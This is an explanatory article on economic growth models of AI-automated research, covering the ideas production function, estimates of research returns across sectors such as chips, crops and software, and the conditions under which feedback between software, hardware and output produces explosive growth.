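# Growth Models with AI-Driven Research: How Differences in Research Productivity Between Sectors Affect Their Conclusions

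## How do growth models describe research, and what does AI change?

A growth model is a small set of equations that economists use to explain why output per person rises over decades. In many of these models, the cause is better technology, which comes from research. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design, which ten factories can use as easily as one, whereas a machine or worker can only be in one place at a time. Because ideas can be shared this way, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers can make everybody richer. Economists now apply the same equations to artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to do part of the research.

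### The ideas production function

The central equation gives the pace of technological progress from the research under way and the technology already in place:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount it gains in a year, and S is research input, which for the moment means the number of researchers. (Most versions put a constant in front. A suitable choice of units makes it 1.)

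The exponent λ is the parallelisation parameter. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas in a year. Jones expects a lower value because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent φ measures the net effect of existing technology on new research. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, an effect economists call standing on shoulders. But the easiest ideas may already have been found, leaving harder ones.

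Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5, with 100 researchers and a technology level of 10,000. Progress is then 10 × 100 = 1,000 units a year, or 10 percent. With 400 researchers, it is 2,000 units, or 20 percent. If technology instead reaches 40,000, 100 researchers also add 2,000 units a year, but that is only 5 percent of the larger base, and returning to 10 percent takes 400 researchers.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate directly:

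growth rate of A = S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

β measures diminishing returns over time. When economists write that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean that β is above 0, which is a weaker condition than it sounds. In the example each researcher adds more units a year than before, and percentage growth falls all the same. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, gives the long-run percentage growth in technology from each 1 percent growth in research input. It is exactly 1 in the example: four times the technology needed four times the researchers.

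### Constant research or growing research

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model with φ = 1. β is then 0, A drops out of the growth rate, and a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate forever. In the model, a larger research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. If the workforce grows exponentially, the growth rate does too.

Jones (1995) pointed out that this did not fit the record, because the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while growth rates stayed roughly flat. A companion article, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), modified Romer's model to fit these facts by setting φ below 1.

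The long-run growth rate in Jones's version follows in a few lines. Let research input S grow at a rate n, and call the growth rate of technology g. The numerator S^λ then grows at λn and the denominator A^β at βg. Their ratio, which is g itself, can stay constant only if the two rates are equal:

λn = βg, so g = λn/β = λn/(1 − φ) = r·n

An economy is on a balanced growth path when every quantity in it grows at a constant rate. This path is stable when φ is below 1. If technology grows faster than r·n, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and technology growth slows; if technology grows more slowly than r·n, its growth speeds up. With r = 1/3 and a research workforce growing at 3 percent a year, technology grows at 1 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

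Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the growth, but sustaining it requires a growing research input and, in the long run, a growing population. On the balanced path A is proportional to S^r, so with r = 1/3, doubling the share of people in research leaves technology 26 percent higher than it would have been, after which growth returns to its old rate. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth likewise drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly set levels. In one case, existing knowledge hinders new discovery so strongly that the balanced path becomes unstable and the economy oscillates.

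### AI as a new kind of research input

As long as S counts people, n can't stay far above population growth for long. AI matters to these models mainly because it loosens that limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Machines can take over tasks in research as well as in the production of goods, and the paper discusses both.

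A task model divides research into many tasks. AI does a share f of them and people do the rest. As f rises, people move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more human attention. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution θ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When θ is below 1, the scarcer tasks limit total research input. Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, in this case, L people with unlimited computing power cannot raise research input above L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−θ)). At θ = 0.5, automating half the tasks can multiply research input by at most 4, and automating 90 percent by at most 100. The limit disappears only when f = 1.

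It is hard to say how large f is today because companies report shares of work, while the models use shares of tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

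Even full automation of research need not produce an explosion. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy in which machines can do the research but ordinary production still needs people. The stock of machines grows with output, and output grows with both technology and the workforce, so research input is now roughly A·L instead of L. Better technology therefore leads to more research, which produces better technology. The long-run growth rate rises from λn/β to λn/(β − λ), where n is now population growth. They use Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of r = 1/3. Growth then rises by half, from n/3 to n/2, but still depends on population growth.

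Trammell and Korinek do expect a burst of faster growth in the meantime. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. They also give reasons why λ and β might change. A laboratory can build larger AI systems as well as more of them, and parts of one well-connected system may duplicate less work than separate people do. An estimate of λ from human research may therefore be too low for AI.

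### When does growth explode on fixed hardware?

The feedback is tighter in AI software research, where an improvement can go straight back into the research without anyone building a factory. Suppose that AI does all of this research (f = 1) on a fixed stock of computing hardware C, and that A measures how efficiently the software uses it. Software twice as efficient then runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the steps. Research input is S = C·A, and putting this into the ideas production function gives

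dA/dt = C^λ · A^(λ+φ), so the growth rate of A is C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger, which is the same as r above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call this explosive or hyperbolic growth. If λ = β, the larger automated workforce exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, technology keeps improving but its growth rate declines towards zero. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It equals 1 at the same threshold, but it is a different number from λ/β.)

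Chan and colleagues work through a case above the threshold. They average estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates for training efficiency. The table compares their case with two invented ones that have the same first doubling time.

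| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive (Chan and colleagues) | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 3 years 5 months |
| Slowing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 141% | about 20 years |

After nine doublings, progress in the explosive case is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the solution to the equation reaches infinity about two months later. In the slowing case, progress has dropped to about a twenty-third of its initial rate. The ratio r determines which side of the threshold a sector is on, but how quickly its progress accelerates or slows depends on the difference λ − β, so two sectors with the same r can accelerate at very different rates.

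There are two reasons to be cautious about the explosive case. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, but λ is usually thought to be 1 or below because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues also describe as potentially questionable the assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A when the gains come from more capable systems rather than cheaper ones.

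Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and treats the equation as describing a period that some limit will end. Chan and colleagues likewise expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Ord also shows that assuming a power function leaves out a possibility. If dA/dt were equal to A · log(A), growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. To reach infinity, the time needed for each trip round the feedback loop has to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to achieve when the work includes long training runs.

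The condition r > 1 also presupposes that AI does everything. Tadepalli drops this assumption and lets the human share of tasks, 1 − f, shrink gradually as technology advances. If a 1 percent improvement in A makes AI labour η percent more plentiful and reduces the human share by μ percent, then an explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − θ)β) > 1

With η = 1, the condition on the left is r > 1. The other condition requires automation to advance fast enough, and exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other. Cheaper AI labour alone is eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do. Wider automation alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks. So growth can explode even if f never quite reaches 1.

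Computing power for experiments may be a harder obstacle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat it as an input to research alongside researchers. If researchers can readily replace experiments (an elasticity of substitution above 1), an explosion again requires r > 1. If they can't, fixed hardware caps research input however many automated researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

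### From one sector to several

All of these results use one λ, one β and one path for f. But Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of r for the whole economy of about 1/3, while Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that r is probably above 1 for AI software, which puts the two on opposite sides of the threshold. Sectors also contribute to one another's growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth in a network of sectors.

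A difference in λ alone can quickly put one field well ahead of another. Suppose AI increases research input a hundredfold both in developing more capable AI, where λ = 0.8, and in making AI safe, where λ = 0.3. Development speeds up 40-fold and safety research 4-fold. If AI can do fewer of the tasks in safety research, that field's input grows less than a hundredfold. The values of β then determine how long each field's lead or lag lasts.

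Models of catastrophic risk use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the hazard rate starts at 1 percent but falls by 2 percent of its value every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 61 percent. Faster capability research can raise the hazard rate, and faster safety research can lower it. When the two sectors differ in λ, β and f, does the hazard rate still fall, only later, or does it rise?

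## How much does research productivity differ between sectors?

The importance of a productivity gap between capability research and safety research depends partly on its size, and economists have measured very large gaps between some sectors. According to the best-known estimates, doubling research input eventually makes computer chips about 32 times as dense, but raises the productivity of the whole US economy by only 25 percent and corn yields by 10 percent. Estimates for software fall in between, some above r = 1 and some below. None of these studies covers AI safety research.

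### Growth per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. In Romer's model, this ratio is constant.

The number of effective researchers is measured as research spending divided by the average earnings of male college graduates, which gives the number of graduates who could have been hired with that money. Less talented recruits earn less, so they add less to the count.

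Computer chips are a clear case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35 percent a year. Keeping up that steady growth took an 18-fold increase in the number of effective researchers over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so it falls by about β percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while technology improved by 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.2. In the economy as a whole, research input has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed slightly, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. Technology improved by about 1.5 percent a year over that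 period, which makes β more than 3.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though diminishing returns are much weaker in chip research. The fall was fast because research on chips grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research grew because so many industries want better chips.

The table gives the results of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) by sector. The whole-economy figure comes from the version published in the *American Economic Review*. The other figures come from the working paper, which gave 3.4 for the whole economy. When λ is 1, r equals 1/β.

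| Sector | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | Total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 | 0.16 or 0.26 |
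| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 0.40 or undefined |
| New drugs | US approvals | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – | – |
| Cancer, all types | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.1% | – | – |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −6.8% or −10.1% | – | – |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – | – |

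Total factor productivity is the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. For crops, the first figure counts only research on better seeds, and the second adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides. For diseases, the first figure measures research effort by all scientific publications, and the second by only those on clinical trials.

Medicine has no β because its output does not grow by a steady percentage. The number of new drugs approved each year shows little trend, and US life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. A β calculated from these figures would depend on the units.

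### How firm are the differences?

The broad ranking stays the same under other measures of research effort. If Bloom and colleagues count only research closely tied to semiconductors, effort on chips rises 8-fold instead of 18-fold. If they count only Intel, it rises 347-fold. Between these extremes, β ranges from 0.14 to 0.39 and r from about 7 down to 2.6, which is still far above the figure for the whole economy.

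The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also reports results using two other wage series. These lower β for the whole economy to 2.5 or 2.6, which raises r to about 0.4, and leave β for chips at 0.2. For agriculture as a whole, β is about 1.6 counting only American research and 2.7 counting research worldwide. American farms use discoveries made in the US and abroad, and it isn't obvious which count is right.

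Individual companies vary too. For publicly traded US firms with three decades of data, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.9 to 1.8, depending on whether they measure progress by sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. This means r is between about 0.6 and 1.1. But sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank.

Falling research productivity may have causes besides a shortage of easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, and that governments may have spent too little on basic research. If so, β partly measures how people choose projects, and estimates from past data may not apply to research done by AI.

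### Why industries differ

Ngai and Samaniego (2011), in *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, built a growth model in which each industry has its own production function for knowledge and consumers value each industry's goods differently. They found that productivity growth differs between industries in the long run mainly because industries produce knowledge differently. In some, past discoveries help later research more, or returns to additional research diminish more slowly.

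Bloom and colleagues likewise explain the rapid improvement of chips by a small β, and suggest that the speed of aircraft, and perhaps education, may improve slowly because β is large. If research input grows by 5 percent a year in every sector, the table's values imply long-run growth of 25 percent a year in chip density, 1.6 percent in the economy's productivity and 0.7 percent in corn yields (counting seed research only).

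Some of this difference comes from the units. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness, B, rises with the square root of transistor density, A, then B grows half as fast as A from the same research, so r is 2.5 instead of 5. More generally, if B = A^κ, measuring B instead of A multiplies r by κ, divides β by κ, and leaves λ unchanged. When Bloom and colleagues use the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor counts, β rises from 0.2 to 0.3 under both alternative wage series, and r falls to about 3.

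An r of 5 for chips and 0.14 for corn therefore doesn't mean that chip research is 36 times as productive in any economic sense. Comparing two sectors in a growth model requires measuring each technology in the units in which it enters that model, which for AI software on fixed hardware means efficiency.

### Software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use this unit for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They track how much less computing power each new version needed to play at the same level between 2013 and 2024. Progress was mostly gradual, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. They estimate r at about 0.8. They also study other kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, summarises their results as returns of about 1.25 across fields including chess and computer vision.

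Ho and Whitfill (2025) give a range of 1.2 to 1.8 for software. Chan and colleagues' average for three fields of AI research, about 1.4, falls within that range. These values are far above the economy's 0.32, but close enough to the threshold of 1 that the true value for software could be below it, given ordinary measurement error. Most of the evidence also comes from chess engines, image recognition and similar programs, and research on those may differ from research on today's largest language models.

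Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a newer figure for progress in language models. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency grew about 2.5-fold each year. Calculating r from this also requires the growth rate of research input over those seven years, and r is very sensitive to it. It would be about 1.35 if input doubled each year and about 0.85 if input tripled.

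The growth of research input is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that a researcher studying computer chess could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from almost nothing, which gives a lower estimate of r.

Ignoring the computing power used for experiments can bias the estimate in the other direction. If computing power grew along with the research workforce, counting only researchers attributes to them progress that the extra hardware helped to produce. The resulting r would be too high for a laboratory whose hardware is fixed.

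Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish to settle some of these questions. They would most like to know how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also estimate that each one-point gain on a general index of AI capabilities has raised AI research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 percent per point.

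### Why growth data do not separate λ from β

The estimates so far are mainly of r, which is harder to separate into λ and β. On a balanced growth path, where research input grows at a steady rate n and technology at a steady rate g, the only requirement is λn = βg. Every pair of values with the ratio λ/β = g/n therefore fits the data equally well, however many years the data cover.

The pairs λ = 1, β = 3.1 and λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 fit the US economy about equally well. The first gives r = 0.32 and the second r = 0.31, so their forecasts are nearly the same as long as research input keeps growing at its usual pace. But if research input suddenly rises a hundredfold, progress becomes 100 times as fast with the first pair and about 32 times as fast with the second.

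Suppose technology was growing by 1.5 percent a year before the surge, and research input then stays at its new level. After one year, technology is 75 percent higher with the first pair and 37 percent higher with the second. After ten years, it is about 3.5 times its starting level with the first pair and 2.9 times with the second. The proportional gap narrows because diminishing returns are steeper in the faster case.

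Modellers often deal with this by assuming a value for λ. *GATE* starts from r = 1.25 and assumes λ = 0.4 for software, which gives β = 0.32. Assuming λ = 1 would have given β = 0.8 and fitted the same evidence, but a hundredfold increase in research input would then speed up software progress 100-fold instead of about 6-fold. However, to set another constant, GATE's documentation combines β = 0.32 with λ = 0.14, which implies an r of about 0.44, below the threshold.

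Bloom and colleagues choose λ = 1 because their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, a lower λ would not reverse the overall trend, and economists have not agreed on an alternative. With λ = 0.75, the economy's research productivity falls by 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.3 percent. They expect λ to be lower for a sudden increase in research than for a gradual one, since people need time to spread out over new problems. Even accurate estimates of λ from decades of gradual growth may therefore be a poor guide to a surge of automated researchers.

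In principle, uneven data make it possible to estimate the two parameters separately. If research funding jumps and progress speeds up immediately, the size of the response indicates λ, and any later slowdown while funding stays high indicates β. Erdil and colleagues compare statistical methods for estimating the parameters, including models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden breakthroughs. They find that the data are often too weak. In many cases, no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect.

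Earlier estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies that estimate λ at between 0.10 and 0.85. Their estimates of φ, the effect of existing knowledge, run from 0.02 to 1.44, which puts β between 0.98 and −0.44. Several of these studies use patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Erdil and colleagues also cite two literature surveys that find only weak diminishing returns to accumulated knowledge but fairly strong ones to adding researchers, which would put λ well below Bloom and colleagues' value of 1.

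### AI safety research

Estimating r for AI safety research in the same way would require several years of data on both research input and how safe AI has become, and the safety data would be harder to obtain.

Medicine is the closest case in the table, because medical research also aims to lower a hazard rate. Bloom and colleagues treat each disease as a constant chance of dying per year, which lets them calculate how many years of life a given fall in that chance saves. This works because heart disease and cancer kill many people every year, so statisticians can measure changes in the death rate. No such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. A year without one would be likely whether the yearly risk was 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

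Researchers could instead measure how often AI systems behave dangerously in tests, but the resulting r depends heavily on the scale. Suppose each tenfold increase in safety research cuts a system's rate of dangerous errors by a factor of ten, from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent. If A is the inverse of the error rate, r is exactly 1. If A is the share of safe actions, it rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, and r is about 0.04 for the first step and 0.004 for the second. A risk model can correct for the scale by adding an exponent that links safety technology to the hazard rate, but researchers then have to measure that exponent.

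The AI systems being tested also change, so a method that halves dangerous errors in one generation may reduce them by less in a more capable one. A flat error rate could mean that safety research achieved nothing, or that it kept pace with a problem that was getting harder.

Research input is also uncertain, since work on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem with artificial light. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's team had a good price series but left the case out because they did not know how to add up all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs.

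Even good data from a field's early years may be a poor predictor of its later research productivity. In Bloom and colleagues' cancer data, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so an estimate of β from the first ten years would have implied that ideas were getting easier to find. Productivity then fell. By 2006, each published clinical trial was saving about one year of life per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985.

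## When research sectors help one another, which of them decides whether growth explodes?

Estimates of r for AI software lie close to the threshold of 1, so software research on fixed hardware could fall on either side of it. But AI can also expand the hardware, since it can help design better chips and the income it generates can pay for more of them. Davidson and colleagues model these connections as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Growth in such a network can explode even if no sector's growth would explode alone. Each task automated counts most in computer hardware, where diminishing returns are weakest.

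### Two sectors

Let A_S be the level of software technology and A_H the level of hardware technology. Suppose that progress in each field helps researchers in the other:

growth rate of A_S = A_H^p / A_S^(β_S)

growth rate of A_H = A_S^q / A_H^(β_H)

The exponents p and q measure the spillovers between fields. If p is 0.5, making hardware four times as good doubles the pace of software research. Each field also has its own diminishing returns, β_S for software and β_H for hardware. If either field stopped improving, the other's growth rate would decline towards zero.

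Now suppose hardware doubles once. Software's growth rate jumps, then falls back as software ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old value when software has doubled p/β_S times. The better software speeds up hardware research in the same way, and hardware's growth rate returns to its old value after a further (p/β_S) · (q/β_H) doublings. If that number is above 1, every trip round the loop produces more doublings than the one before, and growth explodes. The condition is therefore

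p · q > β_S · β_H

In words, the product of the spillovers has to exceed the product of the diminishing returns.

For example, let β_S be 1, β_H be 0.2 and both spillovers be 0.5. One doubling of hardware leads to half a doubling of software, which leads to 1.25 doublings of hardware. Growth explodes because the product of the spillovers, 0.25, is greater than the product of the βs, 0.2. If β_H were 0.3, each doubling of hardware would lead to only 0.83 further doublings, and growth would slow down. Weak diminishing returns in one field can therefore make up for strong ones in the other.

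### Where the spillovers come from

In an economy with AI, the main spillover is AI labour itself. Call the amount of it N, and let K be the number of chips:

N = A_S · A_H · K

Doubling the power of chips, the number of chips, or the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI workers. These workers do a share f_S of the tasks in software research and a share f_H of those in hardware research.

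Davidson and colleagues assume in their baseline that tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. One percent more AI labour then raises a sector's research input by f percent, and in the long run its technology by f · r percent. With a fixed number of chips, 1 percent more AI labour eventually makes software f_S · r_S percent better and hardware f_H · r_H percent better. Both improvements add to AI labour, so growth explodes if

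f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

This is the product rule in another form. AI labour lets each technology speed up research in its own field and in the other, so each sector has remaining diminishing returns of β − λf and receives a spillover of λf. Substituting these into the rule and dividing by β_S · β_H gives the sum.

The sum is useful because it lets modellers add up feedback loops measured separately. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which draws on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had yet to publish, does this informally. It puts r at about 1.2 for software and about 4 for chip technology. Allowing for uncertainty, it estimates the chance of acceleration once AI does all the research at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone, and 75 percent for the two together. The combined chance is lower than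 the 83 percent or so that independent chances would imply, because the same discovery could weaken both loops. For instance, extra intelligence might turn out to help researchers little in either field.

### The general rule

With more than two sectors there are many loops, some of them passing through several sectors, and checking them one at a time becomes impractical. Davidson and colleagues solve this with a feedback matrix. Cunningham and colleagues write its entries as

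M_ij = percentage rise in the yearly gain of technology i when technology j improves by 1 percent

Entries off the diagonal are spillovers between sectors. Entries on the diagonal are 1 − β plus whatever help a sector's technology gives to its own research through AI. Growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue of M is above 1:

ρ(M) > 1

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of changes whose proportions it preserves. In the example with β_H = 0.2, the rows of M are (0, 0.5) for software and (0.5, 0.8) for hardware, and the largest eigenvalue is 1.04. The corresponding mix is a 0.48 percent improvement in software with a 1 percent improvement in hardware. These improvements raise the yearly gain in software by 0.50 percent and the yearly gain in hardware by 1.04 percent. Each percentage increase is 1.04 times the improvement in that technology, so both growth rates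 rise, and the next round starts from the higher rates. With β_H = 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 0.96, so each round lowers the growth rates.

The rule also covers links that run in only one direction. A sector that receives help from AI but gives none back has no influence on whether growth explodes, as long as its own β is above 0. It may not explode even when the others do. In Chan and colleagues' explosive case for software, the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months. Suppose another field has β = 1 and speeds up by only 23 percent when AI labour doubles (λf = 0.3). After those 19 months, that field has made about as much progress as it would have made in seven years at its old pace. Its progress stays finite because the final burst of AI labour is too short for a field that responds so weakly.

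Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this for the economy. They separate "narrow" AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithm research. Software progress could therefore accelerate without output accelerating too, for example if AI systems lacked the data to learn most ordinary jobs.

### The economic loop

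In the technological loops described so far, AI does research that improves AI. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips. This loop works by increasing K and needs no improvement in software or chip design.

Economies have had a similar feedback loop before. Forethought points out that for much of history more food meant more people, who grew more food and thought of better ways to farm. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from its 1960 level. In the automated economy, chips take the place of people in this loop, and investors can add chips much faster than a population can grow.

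The full model has four sectors: software research (S), hardware research (H), general research (A), which improves technology in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services (Y). AI does a share f of the labour tasks in each. One percent more AI labour then leads, in the long run, to further AI labour in four ways:

- software improves by f_S · r_S percent;
- hardware improves by f_H · r_H percent;
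- general technology improves by f_A · r_A percent, which raises output and so the number of chips;
- AI does more of the work in production, which also raises output and the number of chips.

Any initial increase in output leads to a larger one, because part of it is invested in ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output again. If workers receive 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in general technology eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent. With the economy-wide r of 0.32, general research gets a weight of 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. In production, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by 0.6 · f_Y percent at first, and reinvestment raises this to f_Y percent, so production gets a weight of 1.

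Using r = 1 for software and r = 5 for hardware, from the sources discussed earlier, Davidson and colleagues get

f_S · 1 + f_H · 5 + f_A · 0.53 + f_Y · 1 > 1

So automating 1 percent of hardware research does as much to bring about an explosion as automating 5 percent of software research or goods production, or more than 9 percent of general research. (In a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, give hardware research about ten times the effect of final goods production. That ratio fits general research better than goods production.)

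### How much automation is enough?

The table puts several cases into the condition. Its last column gives the time until output reaches infinity in Davidson and colleagues' simulations.

| Tasks done by AI | Software | Hardware | General research | Goods | Sum | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.133 | 0.664 | 0.070 | 0.133 | 1.00 | – |
| 20% of hardware research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
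| 100% of software research only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 67% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 | – |
| 100% of general research only | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | never |
| 15% in every sector | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 | within 6 years |

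The uniform threshold of 13 percent is low mainly because hardware supplies two-thirds of the sum, so it is sensitive to the hardware estimate. Forethought, for example, suggests that human thought is perhaps 60 percent of the input to chip research, and that equipment and other inputs make up the rest. That would lower hardware's effective r, and so its weight in the sum, from 5 to 3. The uniform threshold would then rise to 18 percent, and AI would have to do a third of hardware research to cause an explosion through hardware alone.

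Automating all of software research and nothing else brings the sum to exactly 1, but explosive growth requires a sum above 1. With fixed hardware, software would improve exponentially. If people kept making more and better chips, software's growth rate would keep rising, but it would not reach infinity at a finite date. Any automation of the other sectors pushes the sum above 1. If 5 percent of research in the other sectors is automated, automating about two-thirds of software research is enough, and hardware again contributes most of the rest of the sum.

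Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, is well below two-thirds. If that share of one company's work could stand in for f_S, the other sectors would each need about 11 percent.

Below the threshold, automation raises the long-run growth rate without causing an explosion, and the effect increases steeply as automation rises. If each pass through the feedback loops returns a fraction s of the original push, the total effect is 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) times that push. If the human workforce grows steadily in every sector, the equations above imply that 5 percent automation everywhere multiplies long-run output growth by about 1.5, 10 percent by 3.6, and 12 percent by about 9. Davidson and colleagues report that doubling growth takes 8 percent automation, slightly more than the 7 percent from this simplified calculation. An economy could therefore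 seem to respond only moderately to automation when it is already more than halfway to the threshold.

### How soon would it happen?

Davidson and colleagues simulated these dates using a calibration they call illustrative and back-of-the-envelope. They set the starting point using recent trends in AI progress, hold the automated shares fixed and leave out bottlenecks. They count the years from when the automation is in place, so "within six years" is not a forecast for 2032.

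The run with full software automation reaches infinity about three years before the run with 20 percent automation everywhere, although its sum is lower (1.33 against 1.51). The sum determines only whether growth explodes. The date also depends on how fast each sector is improving at the start and how strongly it responds to a sudden increase in research input. Software is already improving fast, with the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falling by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Full automation of software research acts directly on this fastest-improving sector, which probably explains most of the difference.

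Davidson and colleagues say that output might take many decades to reach infinity if the feedback is only just above the threshold for an explosion. For anyone planning over the next twenty years, sums of 1.01 and 0.99 would look almost the same.

Davidson and colleagues show that the condition for explosive growth stays the same when chips wear out or become obsolete. Depreciation removes a fixed percentage of the chips each year, which matters less and less as growth rates climb. To show this, they adapt a method from Jones (2026), *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, a note that presents a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for an economy with one sector. That proof replaces one by Aghion and colleagues in which Trammell had found an error.

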